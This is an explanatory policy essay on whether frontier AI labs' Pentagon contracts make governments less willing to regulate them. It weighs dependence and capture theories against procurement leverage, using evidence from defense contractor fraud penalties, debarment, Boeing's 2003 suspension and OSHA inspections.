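# Whether frontier AI labs' role as defense suppliers weakens governments' willingness to regulate them

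## The claim, the opposing view and the labs' defense contracts

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google, whose Google DeepMind unit builds its models. In July 2025 all four won contracts with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. These contracts made the federal government a large customer of companies on which it may also impose safety rules. Such rules are binding requirements to test a model, report on it, secure it or withhold it from release.

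Some commentators argue that agencies that need the models become reluctant to restrain the labs that make them, and press the rest of the government to hold back too. Others argue that a government that buys the models gains bargaining power, access and technical knowledge, and can regulate better as a result. Economists and organization theorists developed much of this reasoning in the 1970s, with other industries in mind.

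### How the labs became suppliers

The Pentagon's reliance on Silicon Valley for AI dates back to 2017 and Project Maven, a program to use commercial software to identify targets and produce other battlefield intelligence. Google was the main industry partner. According to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026), Google withdrew a year later after thousands of its employees protested, and the data-analytics company Palantir took over the contract. Google's position had changed by February 2025, when it removed from its AI principles the list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons, as the blogger Dubach notes in *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*.

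The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded the four July contracts, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The ceiling is the most the office may spend under a contract, and the company may receive far less. The office wanted the labs to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of steps toward a goal instead of answering one question at a time.

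The military's uses of the models vary widely. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported that the armed services had been using generative AI for jobs as simple as tech support and finding files. The Pentagon did not say which missions the new contracts would serve, though it had named intelligence analysis, logistics, campaigning and data collection as areas of interest. Staff at the combatant commands and the Joint Staff could already use several models through an Army workspace that runs on Ask Sage. Others used the models through the department's existing data platforms, including the analytics system Advana and the Maven Smart System.

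The stakes are higher with the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform that grew out of Project Maven and that officers use in many targeting operations. Toh and Mullins link it to strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. Its tools include language models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers funded its development. Losing a model that targeting staff rely on is harder for an agency than losing a file-finding assistant, since staff can go back to searching for files by hand. How much harder depends on how long a substitute takes to install.

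### Who needs whom

The defense contracts are small relative to the labs' revenue. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and Anthropic about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026); the OpenAI figure comes from an unnamed source. At those rates, the $200 million ceiling equals less than two days of OpenAI's revenue and little more than one day of Anthropic's. The two companies have counted revenue differently, so the figures can't reliably rank them, but no accounting method would make the ceiling a large share of either company's revenue.

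The ceiling was larger relative to revenue when the companies signed. OpenAI's quarterly revenue nearly tripled in the year after the third quarter of 2025, which implies revenue of roughly $3.4 billion in that quarter. The ceiling was about 6 percent of that. Growth is also not guaranteed. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier, and that its quarterly performance was well below its own projections. If a lab's commercial sales stall, it might value steady public money more than these ratios suggest.

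By contrast, Lockheed Martin, a traditional arms maker, attributed 72 percent of its 2025 sales to the US government, including 63 percent to the Pentagon, in its *Form 10-K*, the annual filing with the securities regulator. Its *2025 Annual Report* gives total sales of $75.0 billion, so those shares come to about $54 billion and $47 billion. (Dubach puts the government share at 92.5 percent, which the company's own figure does not support.) A Pentagon official's threat to stop buying would therefore put most of Lockheed Martin's sales at risk, while the same threat to OpenAI concerns a sum that it earns within three days.

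What the Pentagon would lose is harder to estimate. Anthropic's models were the first that the military deployed on classified networks. The government later barred Anthropic from federal work in a dispute over military uses of its models. Eight months after the ban, in October 2026, Toh and Mullins found it still unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement. They relied on secondhand evidence, mainly press accounts of units struggling to remove Anthropic's model, Claude, from critical systems, though they also cite reports that the military was making wider use of OpenAI's models. Some of the delay in replacing Anthropic comes from security clearances rather than model quality. A new supplier needs cleared engineers before it can work on classified systems, and Dubach puts the average time to process a clearance at 243 days.

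Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik gave the classic account of such lopsided relationships in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). In their theory, an organization depends more on a supplier the more it needs the resource, the more the supplier controls its use, and the fewer other sources exist. They distinguished the size of a purchase from how critical it is. For example, an office may spend little on electricity but be unable to work without it. Power comes from unequal dependence, so neither party can dictate to the other when both need each other badly.

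A government's dependence on a supplier is how badly it would suffer from losing that supplier, given how long a replacement would take. A buyer's leverage is its power to extract conditions by threatening to stop buying, and it grows with the buyer's share of the supplier's income. The Pentagon and Lockheed Martin depend heavily on each other. The Pentagon's purchases from the AI labs are tiny but may be critical, in which case the state needs the labs more than they need the state. Because of this difference, the record of older contractors is only a partial guide to what will happen with the labs.

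### Three things called regulation

People in this debate use "regulation" to mean general safety law, enforcement against a single firm, or the terms of a government contract. Governments' dependence on the labs as defense suppliers affects each of these differently.

A general safety law binds every developer above some threshold, whether or not it sells to the military, so the Pentagon cannot avoid the law's effects by switching vendors. But such a law seldom forces a developer to withdraw a working model. It adds tests, reports and delays, so a military customer has more reason to worry about slower upgrades than about suddenly losing a model.

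An enforcement action targets one company. A regulator may fine it, order it to withdraw a model or, through suspension and debarment, exclude it from government contracts for a time. Fear of losing a supplier ought to have the most effect on decisions about exclusion, and the existence of a second supplier also matters most in those decisions.

Contract terms bind only the buyer and the seller, and they can restrain either one. The buyer may require security measures, and the seller may limit how the buyer uses the product. The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over the second kind of restriction. In February 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars a company's products from covered contracts, after Anthropic refused to allow every lawful military use of its models. A divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court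 to rehear the case, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The penalty was severe, but it punished Anthropic for keeping restrictions the government wanted removed and did not enforce a safety rule. Harsh treatment of a lab is therefore weak evidence about a government's willingness to regulate safety unless we know what the lab did to provoke it.

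### From dependence to leniency

In the best-known theory of why regulators go easy on industry, the industry takes the initiative. *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, treats regulation as something firms try to obtain from the state, because the state can grant subsidies, keep competitors out, hold back substitutes and fix prices. Firms organize because they are few and each has a lot at stake, while the public mostly does not because it is large and each member has little at stake. Politicians supply what the firms want in return for votes and money.

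The result is usually called regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees at the public's expense. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss thought scholars used the term too loosely. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they asked anyone who alleges capture to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and that the industry intended and caused the shift. They also distinguished strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which reduces the benefit of regulation without eliminating it.

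Officials may go easy on a lab because they fear losing its product, even if the lab never lobbied anyone. Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture unless the lab intended it, though the leniency would still be a consequence of the contracts. A claim that defense work has captured regulators therefore requires more proof than a claim that dependence has made them more lenient.

The simplest route from defense supply to weaker regulation is the fear of losing a capability. A military command builds a model into its daily work, engineers connect it to classified data, and the older method falls out of use. When a regulator later considers an order that would take the model away, the command has to consider how many months a working substitute would take, and whoever signs the order will have to answer for anything that goes wrong in the meantime. Dubach argues that the cost of switching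 becomes close to prohibitive once a product sits inside classified systems. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), Geoffrey Gertz and Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, make a similar point about the market as a whole, warning that the government may lose some of its power to protect national security if one AI provider becomes "too big to fail".

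But officials at the Pentagon who fear losing a model mostly don't write or enforce the rules. That work is done mainly in Congress, the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the state capitals, so the buying agency has to lobby the people there. It can testify, comment on drafts, ask for exemptions, or tell a prosecutor that a case endangers national security. Civilian officials find the national security claim hard to contest because they often cannot see the evidence for it. The agency bears all the harm of losing a model but receives only part of the benefit when a safety rule protects the public, so it may sincerely oppose a rule that the government as a whole ought to want. Lobbying between agencies should be the easiest of the routes to document, since it tends to leave a record of letters, briefs and testimony.

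Both the regulator and the buying agency may have to rely on the company for the facts. The military mostly rents access to commercial AI, and Toh and Mullins argue that this limits its capacity to oversee the models, algorithms and data pipelines that guide operational decisions. The people best placed to tell officials how dangerous a flaw is, or how long a replacement would take, work for the supplier, which benefits if officials think the flaw is minor and replacement would be slow. Toh and Mullins are concerned with democratic control over how the military uses AI. Extending their argument to the regulation of the labs also assumes that officials who cannot inspect a product will hesitate to restrict its maker.

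People also move between government and the labs. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former director of the National Security Agency, on its board, and Dubach found the company advertising for defense account directors with Top Secret clearances. An official who hopes for such a job may avoid making enemies at a lab. Influence can also be subtler. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, James Kwak described regulators who come to share an industry's outlook through friendship, status and a sense of common identity, which he called cultural capture. But movement between the two can also have the opposite effect. An official may enforce the rules aggressively to show future employers how well she knows them, and a former general may bring a security culture into a company that lacks one. A few hires are too little evidence to tell which effect dominates.

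Secrecy makes all of this harder to see. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, an essay from before the July 2025 contracts, Leicht argues that once AI becomes a national-security matter, the government can dismiss outside experts by saying they do not know the real capabilities, and can remove decisions about risk from public accountability. If an incident happens on a classified network, legislators may hear of it late or never, and pressure for a new rule does not build. Leicht also expects the change to be hard to undo, because some companies will by then have defense contracts that shield them from competitors, and the Pentagon will have a budget to protect. His essay is a forecast and a warning, but he doubted that the shift was inevitable and could point to how little the military was then spending on AI.

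The argument's weak point is its assumption that the military customer has no stake in safety. Soldiers are the first to suffer when a model fails in the field. A model that leaks data or fails to follow instructions is a bad weapon as well as a public danger, and a competent buyer would want someone to stop the company from shipping it.

### The case that buying strengthens the state

The leverage view starts from that observation. CNAS divides the labs' possible markets into enterprises, consumers, governments and the labs' own internal use, and expects governments and enterprises to be the more cautious customers. Gertz and Kilcrease therefore want governments to use their purchases to signal strong demand for safe and secure AI. An agency would write a security standard or a test into its solicitation, and a lab would have to meet it to win the contract. If the lab sold much the same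 model to everyone, civilian users would get the improvement too. None of this needs a new statute, which is an advantage when Congress is slow.

The revenue figures weaken the case for relying on procurement, because a lab can refuse an expensive condition from a customer that supplies a small share of its income. But Gertz and Kilcrease combine procurement with transparency requirements, clearer legal liability and insurance, so that public buyers' caution adds to pressure from investors, private customers and courts.

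Access is a separate benefit of being a customer. A customer that runs a model on its own networks can observe its failures, test it on classified tasks that no outsider could set, and ask the supplier for logs. A regulator with no contract sees only what the law requires the company to disclose or what the company volunteers. But how much a customer sees depends on what it negotiated, and Toh and Mullins complain that the Pentagon sees too little of the technology it rents.

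Defense contracts may also build the government's expertise. CDAO said the awards would broaden the Pentagon's experience with frontier AI, and it planned to work with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to pool federal buying power. Officials who have run these systems for two years are better able to judge a lab's claim that a test is impossible or a safeguard would be ruinous. Toh and Mullins also want the government to have that expertise. They would keep some commercial purchases while rebuilding the government's ability to develop, maintain and oversee key parts of its own AI infrastructure, especially its data systems. The two sides disagree about whether buying from the labs builds expertise or erodes it. Even where it builds expertise, that knowledge accumulates in the Pentagon, and the people who write safety rules for the public work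 elsewhere.

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke take the argument furthest, predicting a "soft nationalization" in which the US government gradually tightens its control over the labs as AI becomes more important to national security, without taking ownership. The milder measures include contracts and joint research programs. Stronger ones include permanent government liaisons inside a lab, licenses for large training runs and government seats on the board. They think outright nationalization is unlikely because it would threaten the American technical lead, meet fierce legal resistance and achieve little that milder measures could not. Their prediction contradicts the dependence view, which holds that the labs' military importance makes the state hold back.

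However, a government may use its control over a model to keep it out of Chinese hands, or available to its own troops, without asking whether it is safe for the public. Cheng and Katzke themselves expect Washington to avoid measures that would slow American research unless rivals accept the same limits. Their forecast could come true in full and still leave the country with few safety rules. Leicht is wary of the whole trend but suggests that it could lead to safety rules, because Republican legislators with little appetite for regulating a commercial product might accept rules to make a strategic capability safe and reliable.

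The state also has powers that do not depend on its spending. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that Anthropic told prospective investors that government agencies supply less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, but warned that official hostility could drive away commercial customers and partners. SpaceX, the rocket company that absorbed xAI in 2026, is more exposed as a supplier and described good relations with US agencies as critical to its business. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, considers the extreme case of seizure. The Constitution lets the government take private property, including corporate stock, if it pays just compensation, and he suggests that the price for Anthropic could fall well below the $1.4 trillion at which the company hoped to go public.

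These powers show that the labs are not beyond the government's reach. They are much weaker evidence that buying from the labs gives the government leverage, since it could seize a lab's shares or restrict its exports even if the Pentagon had never bought a subscription. A case supports the leverage view only if officials got something from a lab *because* they were its customers.

### A worked example

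A calculation with invented numbers shows where the two views differ. Suppose a lab has broken a safety rule, and a regulator can exclude it from government work. Excluding the lab would prevent 40 units of future harm, but losing its capability would cause 10 units of harm a month until the Pentagon has a replacement running.

If replacement takes six months, the exclusion costs 60 and prevents 40 in harm, for a net loss of 20. If replacement takes one month, the same penalty for the same offense costs 10 and still prevents 40, for a net gain of 30. In general, exclusion is worthwhile when the harm prevented (*H*) is greater than the monthly cost (*c*) times the months of delay (*T*), or *H* > *c* × *T*. Here the break-even point is four months.

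On these numbers, a regulator who spares the lab in the six-month case has made the right choice for the public and has not been captured. The government made its mistake earlier, when it let itself become so dependent on the lab. However, the calculation leaves out deterrence. If sparing one lab leads the others to take their obligations lightly, and the resulting harm exceeds 20, exclusion is the better choice even at six months. Executives can do the same calculation, and a lab that knows the government would need six months to replace it has little reason to fear exclusion.

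The Pentagon may weigh a sanction differently from the government as a whole. If it bears the whole loss of capability but only 8 of the 40 units of harm, because most of the harm would fall on civilians, then even with a one-month replacement it would lose 2 units from a sanction that benefits the country by 30. It would therefore have a reason to lobby against the sanction. Secrecy also reduces how much of the harm is counted, because it hides part of *H* from everyone who might press for action.

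Buying from the labs can also strengthen the government's position. A second supplier already running on classified networks reduces *T*, and in-house engineers reduce it further. Officials who know the technology can estimate *H* themselves instead of accepting the company's figure. By this reasoning, four contracts are safer than one, provided the Pentagon can actually move work between labs.

A fine doesn't take a model away, so *c* drops to zero unless the lab retaliates by withdrawing its service. Dependence should therefore protect a supplier from exclusion far more than from fines. If officials also avoid fining the supplier, they probably have some reason other than fear of losing the product, and capture becomes a more likely explanation.

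### What each view predicts

The cases can discriminate between the views only if each says in advance what it expects.

| Where to look | If dependence weakens regulation | If buying strengthens regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement against one lab | Officials avoid excluding a supplier that is hard to replace, and act once a substitute is ready | Officials act sooner against suppliers than against other labs, on evidence they gained as customers |
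| Rules that other bodies propose | The Pentagon opposes them or asks for exemptions | Pentagon staff lend their expertise and support |
| Contract terms | Agencies drop safety conditions, or never ask for them | Agencies obtain tests and security measures that spread to civilian products or into law |
| General safety law | Rules become weaker or later as military use grows | Rules become stricter or better informed as military use grows |
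| Differences between governments | Those that rely most on the labs regulate them least | Those that buy most from the labs regulate them most effectively |

Some outcomes would support both the claim and the opposing view. An agency might win strict security terms for its own copy of a model while opposing a law that would protect everyone else. Buying the model would then have given the state more power as a customer while weakening it as a regulator.

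A government may dislike regulation for reasons unrelated to defense, such as ideology, campaign money or fear of losing a race with China, so weak rules in a country whose military uses the labs' models prove little on their own. Stronger evidence would be a Pentagon official on record asking another agency to hold back, a penalty imposed on a lab only once a replacement for its model was in service, or one administration treating a supplier and a non-supplier differently for the same offense. The equivalent evidence for the leverage view would be a safety measure that a lab refused when regulators asked for it and later accepted when a customer did.

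## How large defense contractors are penalized and inspected

The Pentagon relied on suppliers it could not easily replace long before it bought AI models, and researchers have decades of data on what happened when those companies broke the law. If dependence makes officials lenient, large contractors should lose government business less often than small ones for similar offenses. Both should still face fines, because fines don't interrupt the government's supply.

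Most of the evidence concerns fraud on government contracts, such as billing for costs never incurred or supplying cheaper parts than promised. In these cases the government is policing its own purchases. The Justice Department prosecutes and collects the fines, while the buying agency decides whether to keep awarding contracts. Fewer studies cover wage and workplace-safety inspectors, who enforce general laws and have no contract to protect. An AI safety regulator would be more like these inspectors than like a buying agency.

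### Share prices after reports of fraud

*Defense procurement fraud, penalties, and contractor influence* (Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk, 1999) examined how investors react when the press reports fraud at a military contractor. According to *Fraud in the DoD* (McLaughlin and Rowe, 2019), the study's sample covered 98 companies, 249 alleged frauds and 396 press reports from 1983 to 1995. The reports announced investigations, indictments and suspensions.

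Their method, the event study, estimates how much of a change in a share price is due to a piece of news. In its usual form, the researcher first works out how a company's shares normally move with the market, then uses that relationship to predict the share's return on the day of the news. The gap between the actual and predicted returns is the abnormal return:

*abnormal return* = *R* − (*α* + *β* × *M*)

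*R* is the share's return that day and *M* is the market's, while *α* and *β* describe how the share usually behaves. Suppose a share with an *α* of zero and a *β* of 1.2 falls 2 percent on a day when the market rises 1 percent. The predicted return was a gain of 1.2 percent, so the abnormal return is −3.2 percent. For a company worth $2 billion, that is a loss of $64 million. Other news also moves share prices, so a single abnormal return is unreliable, but averaging over hundreds of reports cancels out most of the noise.

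Karpoff and colleagues found that shares fell significantly on average after a report of fraud, but much less at the top 100 defense contractors than at unranked companies. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for company size, the characteristics of the fraud and whether the company had offended before. Size could explain part of the gap before those controls, since a $64 million loss is only 0.3 percent of the value of a $20 billion company.

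Karpoff and colleagues also tracked the companies' later sales to the government. Contractors outside the top 100 lost both market value and government revenue, and their losses were related to how much of their revenue came from government contracts. Among the top 100, changes in share value and government revenue were negligible.

McLaughlin and Rowe describe three hypotheses that the study compared. Penalties might be too light to matter to anyone (the "wrist-slap" hypothesis), heavy enough to deter everyone, or imposed mainly on companies the Pentagon can do without (the "influential contractor" hypothesis). The results best fit the third.

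Share prices measure leniency only indirectly, because investors react to all the losses they expect the company to suffer, including fines, lost contracts, legal fees and profits that depended on the fraud. In *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, a study of accounting fraud that uses a similar method, expected legal penalties account for only 8.8 percent of the loss in value. Lost reputation, which leads customers, investors and suppliers to deal with the company on worse terms, accounts for 66.6 percent. A small fall in a contractor's shares may mean that investors expect the Pentagon to forgive it, but it may also mean that the fraud was minor, that the market already knew, or that the company earns most of its money elsewhere. The figures on later government revenue are better evidence, because they record what agencies actually bought.

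The revenue figures don't show why agencies kept buying from the top 100 contractors. Agencies may have had no other supplier, or the contractors may have had political influence. Brogaard, Denes and Duchin found that, among contractors generally, politically influential firms won more and larger contracts, faced weaker competition and looser oversight, and renegotiated terms successfully. If a company with well-connected lobbyists makes something that several rivals could supply, leniency toward it would have little to do with the government's dependence on it.

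### Whether accused companies lose contracts

Samples from press reports can be uneven because journalists prefer prominent companies and sensational allegations. A newspaper may report a modest billing dispute at a famous aircraft maker but ignore the same dispute at a small machine shop. The small companies in such a sample would have committed worse frauds on average, and would lose more business for that reason alone. Controlling for the type of fraud reduces this problem but may not remove it.

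*Fraud Allegations and Government Contracting* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019) uses court filings made under the False Claims Act, which lets a whistleblower sue a company on the government's behalf and keep up to 30 percent of the money recovered. Its data set, obtained through freedom-of-information requests, covers all such allegations, including those that never reached the press. The paper analyzes 296 allegations filed between 2000 and 2012, comparing each company's contracts with the allegedly defrauded agency before and after the filing. Because the filings came at different times, the paper can separate the effect of an allegation from trends that affected all contractors.

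After an allegation, the agencies replaced about 14 percent of their cost-plus contracts with fixed-price ones, mainly when buying services. They did not reduce the total value of their contracts with accused companies. Under a cost-plus contract, the government reimburses the company's costs and adds a profit margin, so the company can earn more by inflating its costs. Under a fixed-price contract, the company receives an agreed sum and covers any overrun.

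An agency can keep buying from an accused company without being lenient, because the government declines to prosecute most of these cases. Stopping purchases at the first allegation would often punish an innocent supplier. When a case did end in a settlement, the agencies cut the value of their contracts with the company by about 15 percent, which is a real penalty but leaves the company with most of its business.

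The sample includes both civilian agencies and the Pentagon, so an average across it can't show whether the companies that are hardest to replace were treated more leniently. Karpoff and colleagues' comparison of ranked and unranked firms is therefore more direct evidence on that point. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos add that a buyer can respond to misconduct by keeping the supplier but switching to contract terms that leave less room for cheating.

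### What large contractors pay in fines

According to figures the Pentagon gave Congress in 2018, 1,059 criminal cases of contracting fraud from 2013 to 2017 ended in convictions of 1,087 defendants, 409 of them businesses (Aftergood 2019, *Defense Contracting Fraud*, Federation of American Scientists). Another 443 civil cases ended in judgments against 546 defendants. Over the same years, the Pentagon signed contracts worth more than $334 billion with contractors that had been indicted, fined or convicted for fraud or had settled fraud cases.

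The $334 billion covers all the business these contractors did with the Pentagon, most of which may have been honest, so McLaughlin and Rowe overstate the fraud when they describe the sum as the value of contracts that fraud "permeated". The figure shows that the Pentagon seldom stopped doing business with contractors that had a record of fraud, but it doesn't measure how much money the fraud cost.

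McLaughlin and Rowe, Air Force investigators studying at the Naval Postgraduate School, asked whether fines stop companies from offending again. Using a database kept by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, they counted 511 fraud cases involving 96 contractors between 1995 and 2018, with $13.5 billion in fines.

The ten largest contractors of 2018 accounted for 332 of the incidents and had paid about $7.4 billion since 1995. That equals 4.8 percent of the value of the contracts they won in 2018 alone, and a far smaller share of everything they sold over the 24 years. Still, the total is not trivial, and it includes about $1.5 billion from Boeing and about $770 million from Lockheed Martin. Some of these penalties may have had little to do with cheating the Pentagon, because POGO's database also covers other kinds of misconduct.

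McLaughlin and Rowe ran a regression on data from 2012 to 2017 to test whether companies that paid larger fines committed less fraud in the same year or in the following one to five years. They found little or no relationship and concluded that fines at current levels do not deter fraud. Their data had 1,021 observations, each covering one company in one year, and 213 of them involved fraud.

The result is weaker than the abstract suggests. The authors call the effect negligible because one extra dollar in fines changes the probability of fraud by less than a billionth, but fines are in the millions of dollars. For a $100 million fine, their preferred same-year estimate is about 7 percentage points, plus or minus roughly 13. This is consistent with a large effect or none, although most estimates for later years are closer to zero and more precise.

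The paper also reports an average of 0.784 for a variable that equals 1 in years with fraud and 0 in other years, but 213 cases in 1,021 observations would give 0.209. The reported figure is close to the share of years without fraud, so the variable may be coded backwards, in which case every estimate has the wrong sign.

The paper presents its result as support for the influential contractor hypothesis. But the regression tests whether fines deter companies and doesn't compare the top 100 contractors with the rest, so the result could also arise if fines fail to deter large and small companies alike.

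### Suspension, debarment and waivers

An agency can also make a company ineligible for new federal contracts by suspending or debarring it. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, an agency may suspend a company on "adequate evidence" of misconduct, without waiting for a conviction. A suspension usually lasts up to 12 months but can continue for as long as an investigation or court case does. Debarment generally follows a conviction or civil judgment and lasts up to three years.

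The regulation treats exclusion as protection for the government rather than as punishment. A company can therefore ask an agency not to exclude it, or to lift an existing exclusion, by showing that it has dismissed the people responsible and reformed its procedures. Large companies have the lawyers and compliance departments to make that argument well, so they may escape exclusion more often than small ones even if officials apply the rules evenly.

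An agency can keep buying from an excluded company if it has a compelling need for the product, and the Air Force and the Army both issued waivers to do so in fiscal 2004, according to *Federal Procurement*, a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. In 2009 GAO also found 25 instances in which excluded companies or people received new awards. *Testimony of POGO's Scott Amey on Using Suspension and Debarment System Effectively* attributed them to officials who didn't check the list of excluded parties, a search engine that missed names on it, and contractors who set up new entities to get around it.

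The government rarely excludes large contractors. POGO's *Federal Contractor Misconduct* (2002) examined 43 large contractors and found that 16 had been convicted of a total of 28 crimes since 1990. The government had suspended only one, General Electric's aircraft division, for five days. The division had pleaded guilty to diverting millions of dollars in US military aid to finance a sale of fighter engines to Israel. POGO's later *Suspension and debarment* found no large contractor among the 43,000 people and businesses then on the government's exclusion list.

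Criminal prosecution is also unusual. In POGO's *Drawing a Bead on Contractor Misconduct*, Neil Gordon calculated that about 7 percent of the more than 2,100 resolved cases in the group's database were prosecutions, and about 2 percent led to jail for an employee. He was writing about L-3 Communications, which had agreed to pay $25.6 million for selling defective gun sights to the military and federal police. The company admitted knowing for several years that the sights performed badly in cold or humid conditions. The government filed no criminal charges and did not exclude the company from government contracts.

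The L-3 case is relevant to the argument that a military customer has its own reasons to insist on safety, because the fault put soldiers at risk and the government still settled for money. However, the government filed claims against the unit's president as well as the company, which Gordon welcomed.

In *U.S. Government Rarely Suspends or Debars Those Responsible for Billions* (2011), POGO told a federal commission that the contracting system relied so heavily on a handful of major companies that it seldom excluded even serious offenders. POGO's totals alone don't prove this, because small businesses and individuals vastly outnumber large contractors and would dominate any exclusion list. A fair test would compare how often large and small companies are excluded for similar offenses. Neither POGO's totals nor the Pentagon's 2018 report provides that comparison. According to FAS, the Pentagon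 report names nine firms that agencies had suspended or debarred but does not identify the other defendants.

The government has also imposed exclusions that had little effect on large companies. In 1989 it debarred Boeing's Washington office for mishandling Pentagon planning documents, but that office sold nothing to the government. In 1985 it lifted General Dynamics' suspension and awarded the company contracts worth $892.2 million the same day. McLaughlin and Rowe cite both cases as evidence that exclusion is not a real option against the largest firms.

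BP is a counterexample. The government suspended the oil company, a top-100 contractor, after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, as POGO reported. BP's offense harmed the public rather than cheating a buyer, so it resembles a breach of an AI safety rule more than fraud does. But several companies sell fuel, so suspending BP did not mean giving up a product that only BP could supply.

### Boeing's suspension in 2003

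Boeing's suspension, the longest of a major defense contractor up to that time, shows how officials behave when they can replace a supplier for some jobs but not others. In 1998 Boeing and Lockheed Martin competed for contracts to launch government satellites on a new generation of rockets. Boeing had about 25,000 pages of Lockheed's confidential documents, detailed enough to reveal much about Lockheed's costs and prices. Boeing took roughly four years to hand them all over, according to Spaceflight Now's *Pentagon strips 7 launches from Boeing Delta 4 rocket*.

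In July 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing launch units and three former employees. It also moved seven launches from Boeing to Lockheed, leaving Boeing with 12 and Lockheed with 14, and disqualified Boeing from three other launches (U.S. Air Force, *AF announces Boeing inquiry results*, 2003). The Los Angeles Times (2003) valued the seven launches at about $1 billion.

The suspension applied only to new business for those three units. Even so, the Air Force soon needed them and granted three waivers in about a year.

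| Date | What the Air Force bought from Boeing | Reason for the waiver |
|---|---|---|
| August 2003 | A $56.7 million extension of a contract to launch GPS satellites on Delta II rockets | To allow the GPS launches to continue |
| September 2003 | A Delta IV launch of a spy satellite from the West Coast, planned for 2005 | Lockheed had no launch pad there |
| August 2004 | A $54 million contract covering four Delta II launches of GPS satellites | National security |

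Furniss reported the first waiver in FlightGlobal, and Satellite Today's *Boeing Wins $54 Million USAF Launch Contract* (2004) covers the third. U.S. Marine Corps Forces, Pacific's *AIR FORCE AWARDS FINAL EELV BUY II* (2003) reproduces the official notice of the second, which describes the waiver as a "compelling need exception" because only Boeing could then fly the mission. In The Seattle Times' *Boeing snares Air Force deal despite ongoing suspension* (2003), Air Force undersecretary Peter Teets said the waiver did not end the suspension.

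In December 2003 the Air Force needed to launch another spy satellite, this time from Florida, where Lockheed could fly its rockets. It gave Lockheed the contract without a competition because Boeing was ineligible, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Officials announce EELV contract award* (2003). For both spy satellites, the decision depended on whether another company could replace Boeing.

The Air Force also began creating an alternative to Boeing on the West Coast. Teets's office let Lockheed build a launch site there and agreed to help with the work, which The Seattle Times reported would cost $220 million. As in the worked example, a shorter replacement time would make a future exclusion cost less. Boeing kept the 2005 launch because Lockheed's site would not be ready in time.

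Overall, the penalty looks substantial. Boeing lost $1 billion in launches, much more than the roughly $111 million that the two waivers for GPS launches were worth. The suspension lasted 20 months, although Teets had initially said it might end in as little as 60 to 90 days. When the Air Force lifted it in March 2005, Boeing could not charge the Air Force for its legal costs and had to accept an outside compliance officer, a retired general who had run the Air Force's materiel command. Jablonski reported in *Air Force lifts Boeing suspension* that the company had also repaid $1.9 million that the Air Force had spent reviewing the case.

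The Air Force's dependence on its suppliers may still have helped end the suspension. In FlightGlobal's *Manufacturer free to bid for launch contracts after 20-month ban is lifted*, Teets called it imperative to have two proven launch systems and was pleased to have Boeing back for that reason. The Air Force expected to award contracts for another 18 to 24 launches the following year. It had been able to punish Boeing because Lockheed could also supply launches, but with only those two in the market, permanently excluding Boeing would have left it dependent on Lockheed.

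### Safety and wage inspectors

The evidence so far concerns the government as a buyer that wants what it paid for. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency, buys nothing from arms makers, so it would gain nothing from treating them leniently unless the Pentagon's interests influenced it.

Abdurakhmonov, Yu and Shi (2026) looked for such an influence in their *Organization Science* paper, *Unraveling the Impact of Distributed Government Authority*. They combined data on Pentagon contracts with data on OSHA's oversight of the contractors, focusing on oversight that the agency can choose whether to carry out. They found that fixed-price contracts were associated with less frequent oversight and cost-plus contracts with more.

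They attribute the difference to what inspectors infer from each type of contract. Before signing a fixed-price contract, the Pentagon vets the company extensively and sets the budget, which the researchers think reassures OSHA that the company is less likely to behave opportunistically. Under a cost-plus contract, the company has more freedom and is reimbursed for what it spends, so inspectors watch it more closely. The researchers also examined how contract length and bad press about a company's labor practices alter the pattern.

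A fixed-price contract shouldn't necessarily reassure inspectors, because the company keeps every dollar it saves, including dollars saved on guardrails and training. If inspectors relax because the Pentagon has checked the company's finances, they may be relying on a review that had little to do with safety.

The study supports one part of the dependence argument, since it finds that a regulator outside the Pentagon acts differently depending on the Pentagon's contracts. But oversight was greater with cost-plus contracts, which agencies use for development work and for complex or urgent needs, where a supplier is probably harder to replace. If the regulator were afraid of losing suppliers, we would expect less oversight there. Development work may also be more dangerous, which would attract inspectors regardless of the type of contract.

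Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that agencies move companies accused of fraud toward fixed-price contracts. If OSHA doesn't know this change was a precaution and treats the fixed price as a sign of a trustworthy company, a fraud allegation could lead to fewer safety inspections. Neither study tested this possibility.

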